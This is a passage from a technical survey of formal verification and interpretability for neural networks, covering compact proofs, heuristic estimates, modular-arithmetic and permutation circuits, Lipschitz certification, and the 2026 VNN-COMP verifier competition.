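Hilton's argument starts from the error terms. A proof must allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. Ruling them out means proving that something has no structure, which mathematicians often cannot do. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has found a reason to doubt it.

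ARC instead proposes heuristic explanations, which assume no structure except where someone has pointed it out, as its estimates for random networks do. This gives an estimate of one tenth for the frequency of each digit in π. For the leftovers of the attention matrix, one would treat the entries as random and estimate that they cancel. Gabriel Wu built such an estimator for the same kind of transformer in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024). It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to Hilton, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are. Wu estimated a slightly different quantity, the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer on sequences of distinct numbers.

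Without a proof, ARC grades explanations by counting bits of surprise. Hilton illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight inputs and outputs "true" on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip that came up "true", for a total of 256 bits of surprise. An observer who notices that the last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs, uses 1 bit for the observation and is left with about 106 bits of surprise. The lower half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the upper half, gate by gate. Checking this takes 23 bits in total and leaves no surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true, so in this case the best explanation is also a proof. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, Hilton would not expect to find anything better than treating the output as random.

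This approach gives up the guarantee. The explanation based on the OR gate predicts that the circuit is true 75% of the time. The right figure is 100%, and nothing in the explanation reveals the error. In the attention matrix, an estimate that treated the leftovers as random would predict a largest difference of 1.31 instead of 1.85. That error is harmless because both figures are far below 7, but we know this only because Gross and colleagues computed the true value. In a network where no one can compute it, the estimate may miss a connection that matters, including one that somebody has hidden on purpose. ARC hopes to reduce this risk by searching thoroughly for structure, ideally during training, though even a thorough search gives less assurance than a certificate.

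The experiment does not settle which view is right. Noise weakened the proofs that avoided multiplying matrices, but avoiding it was unnecessary for this network. In the interview with Filan, Gross said he had not found any fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks, and he suggested two ways to deal with noise. If the noise serves no purpose, further training could suppress it. If it is a side effect of something useful elsewhere in the network, one might rearrange the weights so that the parts avoid interfering by design rather than by luck. For instance, random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, but confirming this requires comparing every pair, while for vectors chosen by a rule, a proof can take much less computation.

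### Since 2024

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one architecture and one task, as did the researchers who later applied the method to arithmetic networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up from June 2026 with Gross among its authors, looks for a procedure that would work for any model. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to express the first one's internal activity, in all layers at once, as a sum of a few "features" from a learned list. The proof takes the crosscoder's description as the explanation and bounds how far the real network departs from it. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error after layer $l$ and $K_l$ is that layer's Lipschitz constant, then

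$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{(new error in layer } l).$$

After many layers, the early errors are multiplied by a product of Lipschitz constants, which is the same weakness the norm-product bound has. Each layer also adds a large new error, mostly because several features act on the same neuron and their effects are not additive.

The team tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within a single nonlinear layer but none for the whole model, and they say the method is not yet practical for large networks. They did reduce the interactions by penalizing all but the strongest feature at each neuron while training the crosscoder. This raised the strongest feature's share of the total effect at a neuron from about 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy. With a suitable penalty, keeping only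 the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full description achieved in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty.

ARC's alternative has had difficulty with much smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and two inputs, ARC analyzed the linear pieces one by one and predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. For a network with 32 parameters and three inputs, ARC could still roughly match the efficiency of random sampling by using approximate symmetries.

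The next network has 432 parameters and ten inputs, and it is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many linear pieces to list. The researchers identified the role of five of its 16 hidden neurons, two of which keep track of the largest number so far. They used this to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network, and they had no good way to account for the errors in their approximations. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does.

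In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described this target as surprisingly difficult. Seeking an estimate instead of a proof removed the need to bound the noise, but the rest of the network still had to be understood. That has not been easy, even though the task is simple and the network has only 432 parameters.

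## Networks trained on modular addition and permutation groups

The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has no ReLUs. In 2024, Gross co-authored two follow-up projects that produced compact proofs for networks with ReLUs. The networks in one project add numbers modulo $p$, and those in the other compose permutations. Both tasks have very short rules, and in both projects the researchers trained many networks that differed only in their random seeds.

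### Addition with waves

Addition modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after division by $p$, so 40 + 30 is 11 modulo 59. The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols and gives a score to each of the $p$ possible answers. Trained networks usually solve the task with waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each hidden neuron becomes a cosine at a single frequency, and how the combined outputs of neurons with different phases and frequencies determine the answer.

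Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied one-layer transformers with $p = 59$ and 512 ReLUs, whose attention always gives both numbers equal weight. They trained them on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs until they answered every pair correctly. Such a network represents a number $a$ by $\cos(ka)$ and $\sin(ka)$ for a few values of $k$. In the network they examined most closely, $k$ is $2\pi/59$ times 12, 18, 21 or 22. Averaging the waves for $a$ and $b$ gives

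$$\tfrac12\big(\cos ka + \cos kb\big) = \cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}.$$

The sum $a + b$ now appears, but at half the original frequency. The ReLU layer doubles it. Each neuron mostly handles one $k$, shifts the incoming wave by its own phase $\phi_i$, and has output weights close to $\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$ for each answer $c$. If there are many neurons with well-spread phases, adding up their outputs approximates an integral:

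$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23 \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 59. The score also contains the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, so one frequency is not enough. If $a$ and $b$ differ by 27, frequency 12 contributes only 3% of its full strength, but frequency 22 contributes 98%.

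### One bound for every pair of numbers

We can picture the sum over neurons as rectangles under a curve, with one rectangle per neuron. The width comes from the neuron's weights and the height is the curve's value at $\phi_i$. To bound the error, Yip and colleagues write $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ as $(z + |z|)/2$. The first half is linear, so a checker can multiply it out. For the second half, the slope of the curve is at most 2, and the error is therefore at most

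$$2\sum_i \int_{\text{rectangle } i} |\phi - \phi_i|\,d\phi.$$

This formula does not contain $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one pass over the neurons covers all inputs. A second term allows for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

Running the layer on every pair takes about $3{,}481 \times 512 \times 128$ multiplications, or 228 million. The target number of proof steps is proportional to the number of parameters in the layer plus the number of inputs, which is about 69,000 here if we ignore constant factors. The table gives the errors relative to the average size of the integral.

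| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as meaningful, since predicting zero everywhere would have an error of 1. Their bound is 10 to 16 times the actual error, and it does not prove that the network's answers are right. If $a = b$, the four frequencies have equal weight, and the right answer scores 1, then the answer 19 above it scores 0.47. The bounds allow an error of about 0.35 in each score, so the proof does not rule out that this wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

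Part of the looseness comes from assuming the steepest slope everywhere, and part comes from the uneven phases. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as irregular as the gaps between randomly placed points. With perfectly even gaps and exact doubling, the same formula would give about 0.20 instead of 0.70. In the real network, a region with too many rectangles often lies next to one with too few, and their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues did not know how to compute this cancellation efficiently.

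The network doesn't need evenly spaced phases to work. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with Fourier weights and random phases adds correctly with probability tending to 1 as its width grows. Like other theorems about random weights, this doesn't prove that any particular network is correct. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) reports similar cancellation in networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The trained network was about six times more efficient than the most obvious exact solution, but the tradeoff was that unwanted terms cancelled only approximately.

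Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 transformers with different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. They computed bounds only for these 100, which had 358 combinations of network and frequency. The actual errors were small in 82% of the combinations, and the median bound for those was about 0.47 in the table's units.

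### Permutations of five objects

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden ReLU layer to compose permutations of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 permutations, $x$ and $y$, as arbitrary symbols. It then scores all 120 as possible answers for $xy$, the result of applying $y$ first and then $x$.

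The simplest circuit that Wu and colleagues found is easier to follow without its original notation. Give the five places different numbers $a_1, \dots, a_5$. For every object $j$ and place $i$, one neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_{x^{-1}(i)} - a_{y(j)}\big),$$

where $y(j)$ is the place to which $y$ moves object $j$, and $x^{-1}(i)$ is the place whose contents $x$ moves to $i$. The neuron then lowers the score of every answer that moves $j$ to $i$. If $xy$ really does move $j$ to $i$, the two places are the same and the neuron outputs 0. No neuron therefore lowers the score of the right answer.

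A wrong answer moves the five objects to five places, so five neurons can lower its score. The differences inside their ReLUs sum to zero, because each $a$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Since the answer is wrong, some difference is not zero, so at least one is positive, and its neuron lowers the wrong answer's score below the right answer's.

This circuit needs 25 neurons and is based on a representation, which assigns a matrix to every permutation so that composing permutations becomes multiplying matrices. Trained networks combine several circuits based on different representations. Two of these representations use 4×4 matrices, but a circuit for one needs at least 25 neurons and a circuit for the other at least 100. Networks learn the one that needs fewer neurons far more often. This is evidence for the second step of the argument from simplicity, that training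 prefers simple weights as well as simple functions.

### Three checkers

The circuit has a symmetry that shortens the proof. Its score for an answer $z$ depends only on the permutation $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z = xy$. Checking a perfect version of the circuit on one pair $(x, y)$ is therefore enough to verify it on all 14,400 pairs.

Wu and colleagues built a checker on this explanation. The certificate lists the circuit and the role of each neuron. The checker uses this list to construct an idealised network, confirms that it has the symmetry, and runs it once to find the margin between the correct answer's score and the next highest. It then uses norms of the differences between the two networks' weights to bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. The checker counts an input as proved if the margin exceeds this bound. The guarantee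 remains valid even if the list is wrong, though it may be weaker.

The second checker used an explanation that Stander and co-workers had proposed for the same task. They observed that each neuron's input weights are nearly constant on cosets, which are sets of permutations such as all those that move object 1 to place 3. A neuron's input is near zero when the product $xy$ belongs to a particular coset, and otherwise the neuron favours answers outside that coset. The third checker ran the network on every pair.

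| Checker | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Symmetric circuits | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

All these proofs are short by the definition of a certificate. The networks have separate weights for each permutation, so even running every pair takes only polynomial time, as it does for modular addition. An explanation can lower the exponent. With $m$ neurons and $|G|$ permutations, it reduces the time from order $m|G|^3$ to order $m|G|^2$. For 120 permutations, this could in principle save a factor of 120, but the measured saving was a factor of three.

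### What differed in the failing networks

The checker based on symmetric circuits gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, but it guaranteed close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 networks departed from the explanation in at least one of two ways. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for the entire overall average, so the proofs for the 45 guaranteed almost nothing.

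In some of these networks, the neurons of one circuit do not share the numbers $a_1, \dots, a_5$. The five differences for a wrong answer then may not add up to zero. The scores also depend on the particular $x$ and $y$, so one pair can no longer represent all pairs. Other networks lack the neurons for some combinations of object and place, which also breaks the symmetry.

The networks all had the same task, architecture and training procedure, and practically all their answers were right. They therefore computed practically the same simple function, so its simplicity cannot explain why the method certified one network and not another. The difference lies in the weights that each random start led to. This makes it hard to infer short proofs from the function and the training method alone.

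### Messy networks or missing explanations

The failing networks may be messier, or they may follow a pattern that nobody has described. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that they are messier. Networks whose neurons did not share the same numbers tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor local minimum. Sharing the numbers is also one way to give all inputs the same margin, which solutions with the largest possible margin must do. If the failing networks are just messier, a stronger preference for small weights might have produced networks that were easier to certify.

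However, a failed proof is weak evidence that a network is messy, because the explanation behind the proof may be incomplete. The coset checker failed on all 100 networks, including those for which the other checker guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy. The coset observation was true of every network, but it left the size of the neurons' outputs and much of their output weights undetermined, so the checker had to use worst-case values for them.

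The failing networks also show signs of unexplained structure. Where the neurons of a circuit did not share one direction (the vector behind $a_1, \dots, a_5$), their directions still lay in a two-dimensional plane. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with missing neurons approximate the full sum by an integral, as the addition networks do. They have not yet turned either idea into a proof.

Modular addition supplies a case in which apparent mess turned out to be useful. Yip and colleagues noticed that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This secondary wave contributes a term proportional to

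$$-\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The term favours the right answer where the main wave is weakest, because $\cos(k(a-b))$ is near −1 when the main factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$ is near zero. A formula without this correction explained 86% of the variation in the scores, while one in which the score no longer depends on $a - b$ explained 98%.

Experiments can also support the wrong explanation. Stander and co-workers tested their coset explanation by altering trained networks, for example by flipping the signs of the input weights or replacing each ReLU with an absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53 and saw changes in the same direction. But the coset explanation cannot be right for those networks, because 53 is prime and the group has no nontrivial cosets.

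Later work on addition mostly favours a shared mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that seemingly different solutions all implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja et al.) compares hundreds of circuits and finds that two architectures previously thought to learn different algorithms use equivalent representations. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reaches a similar conclusion across architectures and seeds. These results make it more plausible that an explanation is missing, but they do not settle the question for permutations. Networks that share an algorithm can also differ in how far their weights depart from it, and a proof has to bound that departure.

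The training method also affects these details. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a modified learning rule made networks that add modulo 31 spread their computation over more frequencies. Yet the outputs had the same form for every seed and every rule, with the correct answer's score hardly depending on the difference between the two numbers being added.

A fast checker that succeeded on the 45 failing networks would show that the explanation was incomplete. To show that the networks themselves are harder to certify, someone would have to prove that no such checker exists.

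### Does geometric simplicity force the Fourier mechanism?

A theorem about which weights are simplest would reduce the guesswork. In *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), Levine posed the open problem of proving such a theorem for modular addition. Levine measures simplicity by degeneracy, using a number called the learning coefficient. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. For example, $\lambda$ is 1 for the loss $a^2 + b^2$ and 1/2 for $a^2b^2$, which is zero along two lines. A smaller coefficient means that more of the nearby weights fit almost perfectly.

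Levine's problem concerns networks with one hidden layer of at least $2p - 1$ neurons, where $p$ is odd. Each neuron looks up one number for $a$ and one for $b$, adds them and squares the result. Some exact solutions have a Fourier form, in which every neuron that contributes to the output uses a single frequency. The problem is to determine whether, within a bounded region of weights that contains such a solution, every exact solution with the smallest learning coefficient has this form. The first interesting case has $p = 5$ and nine neurons. A proof would connect degeneracy to a mechanism that people can read from the weights, while a counterexample would show that the most degenerate solutions in such a region need not have the Fourier form.

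In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the learning coefficient of the same kind of network. Under conditions on the architecture, a typical solution with $K$ neurons has a coefficient of $K(3p-1)/2$. This is half the number of weights, reduced only by the freedom to rescale each neuron. They note that special solutions can have smaller coefficients. Levine asks about these special solutions, which the formula does not cover.

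Simplicity can also mean having a large margin. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves that in a wide enough network with one hidden layer, each neuron in the largest-margin solution has a single frequency, and together the neurons use all the frequencies. For adding two numbers modulo 59, 232 neurons are enough. Most of Yip and colleagues' transformers, which have a different architecture, used only three to five of the 29 available frequencies. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training does not always align a single ReLU neuron to one frequency.

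A positive answer to Levine's problem would not show that gradient descent finds the most degenerate solutions, because the theory behind the learning coefficient describes Bayesian learning, which gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. Cullen and colleagues observed that the estimated coefficient rose and then fell as their networks began to generalize, which fits a move towards simpler solutions. But its final value grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width learned the task. They infer that a wider network is not just a narrow one with redundant neurons, so training may not have selected the most degenerate solution available.

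## Image classifiers from ordinary training and from training for verification

A checker can compare a network trained on modular addition with the known rule, but nobody can write down a short rule for telling cats from dogs in photographs. Proofs about image classifiers therefore usually concern robustness around a single image, and they rely on general methods such as Lipschitz bounds, convex relaxation, and branch and bound. Evidence of how well these methods work comes from measurements of trained networks and from yearly competitions between verifiers.

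### Two estimates of the same constant

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how far the norm-product bound exceeds the actual slopes of trained networks. A network's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input coordinate, and its spectral norm is the steepest slope at that point. The largest of these norms over the training examples is a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant, because the network changes that fast at one of the examples, and the norm-product bound is the upper estimate.

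One test used a network with two hidden layers, trained to separate three classes of points in the plane. The lower estimate was 136 and the norm product was 389. Because the inputs were two-dimensional, the test could also sample a million points across the whole input square. The steepest slope found was 144, so the lower estimate was nearly right.

For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the photographs of ImageNet, the two estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The norm product was around $10^{27}$ before training. If a classifier's highest score leads the next by 10 and its Lipschitz constant is 100, its answer cannot change within a distance of $10/(100\sqrt2)$, or about 0.07. The $\sqrt2$ appears because the difference between two scores can change at most $\sqrt2$ times as fast as the whole vector of scores. A bound $10^{40}$ times too large reduces the certified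 distance to $7 \times 10^{-42}$. Neighbouring colour values in an ordinary digital image are 1/255 apart, so this certificate covers only the original image.

ImageNet inputs have 150,528 dimensions, too many to sample densely, so Khromov and Singh looked where steep slopes seemed likely. For the smaller ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and averaged them in pairs, which raised the typical slope by less than a factor of two. For six small networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the images with adversarial examples changed the lower estimate by at most 6%. These checks make it plausible that the lower estimate is close to the true value near the data, but they don't certify it, because they would miss a steep region between the sampled points. Random networks have the same gap, but a theorem limits how common the exceptions are.

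### Width, depth and training time

Wider networks can be smoother. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the lower estimate was 148 with 5 channels in the first layer, 756 with 10 channels and 106 with 40. The estimate peaks near the width at which a network has as many weights as there are training images and can only just fit them. Beyond that width, the extra weights allow the network to fit the same images more smoothly. Khromov and Singh found that the norm product rises and falls similarly with width, which favours the argument from simplicity.

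In trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 64 neurons, the bound became looser as layers were added, because the lower estimate grew roughly as the square of the depth while the norm product grew roughly as the depth to the power 3.3. Before training, the lower estimate fell with depth.

Training itself raises both estimates. A network with 256 hidden neurons, trained on a small dataset of digit-like signals, ended with both more than 60 times higher than at the start. With 65,536 neurons, the lower estimate grew 40-fold and the norm product tenfold. In ResNet50, the trend fitted to the last third of training multiplies the lower estimate by about 1.2 between epochs 60 and 90, and the norm product by about 19. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

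Steeper slopes alone do not make a network less robust. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 makes every slope and every lead ten times larger but changes no answer. The ratio of the two estimates does not depend on this scale, and in ResNet50 it was still growing late in training. Training made the norm-product bound looser in this practical classifier, whereas gradient flow in deep linear networks makes the bound exact in the limit.

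### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

An engineer can avoid the gap by choosing layers whose norms multiply to 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the norm product is 1 at any depth. The certified distance is then the highest score's lead over the second highest, divided by $\sqrt2$. Once a checker has confirmed the layer norms, it needs to run the network only once per image.

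Ordinary gradient descent does not keep matrices orthogonal. Designers can add a penalty on the difference between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix, but this usually makes the weights only close to orthogonal. They can also train an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and use $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ as the weights, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. A few designs instead use an optimizer that moves along the curved surface formed by the orthogonal matrices. In all cases the loss must also reward large leads, because otherwise the certificates are valid but the certified distances are close to zero.

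Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 image to compare an ordinary 56-layer network with one designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The ordinary network's highest score led by 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The other network's highest score led by only 0.34, but this was enough to certify its classification within a distance of 0.24, more than three times as far.

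The guarantee lowers accuracy, though Brau and colleagues do not rank the designs or give a single figure for the drop. They describe a temperature setting in the loss that improves certified accuracy at large distances but causes a stronger drop in accuracy on unchanged images. More training data improves certified accuracy slowly. In one study they cite, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5%, and in another, artificially generated images added up to 8%.

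The limit on the slope may not be the cause of the loss. According to a theorem in the review, residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate, to any accuracy, any single-output function with the same constant on a closed and bounded set of inputs. (A residual network adds each layer's input back to its output.) So for two classes, these networks can in principle approximate the right function, and the difficulty seems to be finding it from limited data with a network of reasonable size.

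The method does not transfer directly to transformers, because the slope of a standard attention layer has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Certificates from this family have also been wrong in practice. A team that formally verified a certifier found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known design. In one demonstration, a model was certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed. One general danger is that the usual algorithm for spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified distance too large.

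### What verifiers decided in 2026

Verifiers that split cases do much better on ordinary architectures than the norm product. The yearly competition VNN-COMP gives them networks, properties and time limits, and counts how many queries each verifier decides. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,373 queries in the main track, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds.

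α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, as it had the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It is a branch-and-bound verifier that bounds each ReLU by straight lines and adjusts their slopes to tighten the final bound. In 2026 it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, leaving 209 queries, or 6%, undecided. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, deciding 3,108 queries.

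The worst-case theory does not predict such a success rate. For example, one benchmark uses networks with 1,750 ReLUs, so a case tree could have up to $2^{1750}$ leaves. α,β-CROWN still proved 25 properties of these networks with a time limit of about 30 seconds per property.

The overall figure is flattering, however. Almost a third of the queries concern networks with 128 ReLUs and 30 inputs that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN decided all of them. Eight benchmarks consist of image classifiers, and they contain 200 of the 209 undecided queries. Their results for α,β-CROWN were:

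| Benchmark | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Challenging certified training | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| MetaRoom | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

On image classifiers, the best verifier left 20% of queries undecided. Most of the proofs are for networks or queries that had been made easier to verify. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN, a method for computing bounds. For the transformers, the proposers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and trained mainly on adversarial examples. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by less than a thousandth of a degree. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, far more than any other network in the table, but some of its queries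 allow only one pixel to change.

The traffic-sign networks are closer to ordinary training, since their proposers describe no training for robustness. Unlike the other networks, they have weights of 1 and −1. Each query allows every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. Of the 45 claims, 36 were false, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

CORA comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its proposers trained one architecture on three datasets with ordinary training, interval bound propagation and a third method based on sets of inputs. The competition's totals combine the three methods, so they don't show how much each helped. False claims outnumbered proofs by five to one, so most of the claims that the verifier could not prove were false.

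### Are the answers certificates?

A successful run of a sound verifier is itself a proof, much like the runs whose operations Gross and colleagues counted for their transformer. If α,β-CROWN proves a property in 100 seconds, a computer can check that proof in about 100 seconds by repeating the run. In that practical sense, nearly 2,000 of the queries have short proofs.

This relies on the verifier being sound, and the competition does not require proofs that a separate checker could confirm, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal. They do check counterexamples by running the network on them, which exposed 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN.

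A wrong claim of safety is harder to catch, because refuting it requires a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT answered "safe" on all 200 queries and received full points, whereas α,β-CROWN answered "safe" on 123. But its proposers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. The 77 extra answers may be correct, but they come with no proof that anyone can check.

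### Loose methods and hard networks

Running several verifiers on the same network can sometimes show whether a proof attempt failed because the method was too loose or because the network lacks a short proof. On the CIFAR-100 networks, PyRAT proved 88 properties, NeuralSAT 104 and α,β-CROWN 127. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are sound, it proved at least 39 properties that PyRAT did not, and PyRAT failed on those because of its method or speed, not because of the network.

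The ACAS Xu benchmark also shows that verifiers can time out on networks that have short proofs. It contains 186 queries about 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first posed these queries in 2017, verification took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided every query within about two minutes, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. Both the tools and the hardware had improved, but the networks were the same.

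SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples, then tries the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN, and never splits a case. It proved 544 properties in the main track, a little over a quarter of the winner's total. It ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so speed may explain part of the difference. On a malware benchmark, though, it came within one proof of α,β-CROWN, so verifying those networks required almost no case splitting.

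Difficulty can also come from the weights alone. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that the input $s$ of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is then stable and outputs $s$. But for every $s$,

$$s = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-s),$$

and both ReLUs on the right are unstable. At $s = 2$, the triangle relaxation allows the right-hand side to be as large as 2.5.

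The competition included 120 queries with a mixture of original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all of them, PyRAT 78% and SuperSimple 43%. Rewriting leaves the function unchanged, so any extra difficulty it causes cannot come from the function. The zero networks that encode formulas are an extreme example of this, but here the original networks came from earlier benchmarks. A certificate for a rewritten network could describe how to undo the rewriting and then prove the property for the original. This would keep the proof short even if the extra ReLUs make the rewritten network hard for a verifier.

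Comparing tools cannot settle a query that every tool leaves undecided. The query may have a short proof that no current method finds, only long proofs, or a counterexample that nobody has found.

### What training for verification buys and costs

Kaulen, who proposed the "challenging certified training" benchmark, supplied the clearest figures on networks trained for verification. He trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes interval bounds into the loss, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives percentages of all test images. The last column is the remainder of the accuracy, assuming the verifier timed out only on correctly classified images.

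| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 21.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

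Overall, the verifier timed out on only 5% of the 60,000 queries for these networks, even though the images were unselected.

At a radius of 8/255, training for verification lowers accuracy. The networks classify about 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for the smaller network that Mao and colleagues trained on adversarial examples at that radius. At 2/255 the loss of accuracy is much smaller, and the best networks combine an accuracy above 80% with certificates for most images.

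The two networks at 2/255 also show that proofs can be harder to find for a more accurate network. The wide network is more accurate, and about the same share of its answers fails, but its certified share is 5.8 percentage points lower because its undecided share is more than twice as large. If every undecided answer were robust, the wide network would be more robust, at 74.6% against 72.6%. Khromov and Singh found that extra width beyond a certain point makes ordinary networks smoother. Here, extra width made the proofs harder to find without making the network visibly less robust.

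Kaulen concludes that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for this kind of training. Better certified accuracy has little practical value if the certificates take too long to compute.

### How the queries are chosen

Verifiers' success rates depend heavily on the choice of queries. The competition's 60 queries about the six networks in the table above include 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out at 1,000 seconds and 18 that had taken it at least 100 seconds. It left 37% of the 60 undecided, compared with 5% over the full test sets. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark also made it harder by removing every image that plain CROWN could certify, which may be why SuperSimple proved nothing there.

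Other choices make the queries easier. Proposers set the radius and the time limit for each query, and the time limits across a benchmark normally cannot total more than six hours. In 2025 and 2026, a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participating tool teams voted for it, and a team has little reason to vote for queries that its tool cannot decide. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers. Teams are also allowed to tune their tools to each benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as one idea for future competitions.

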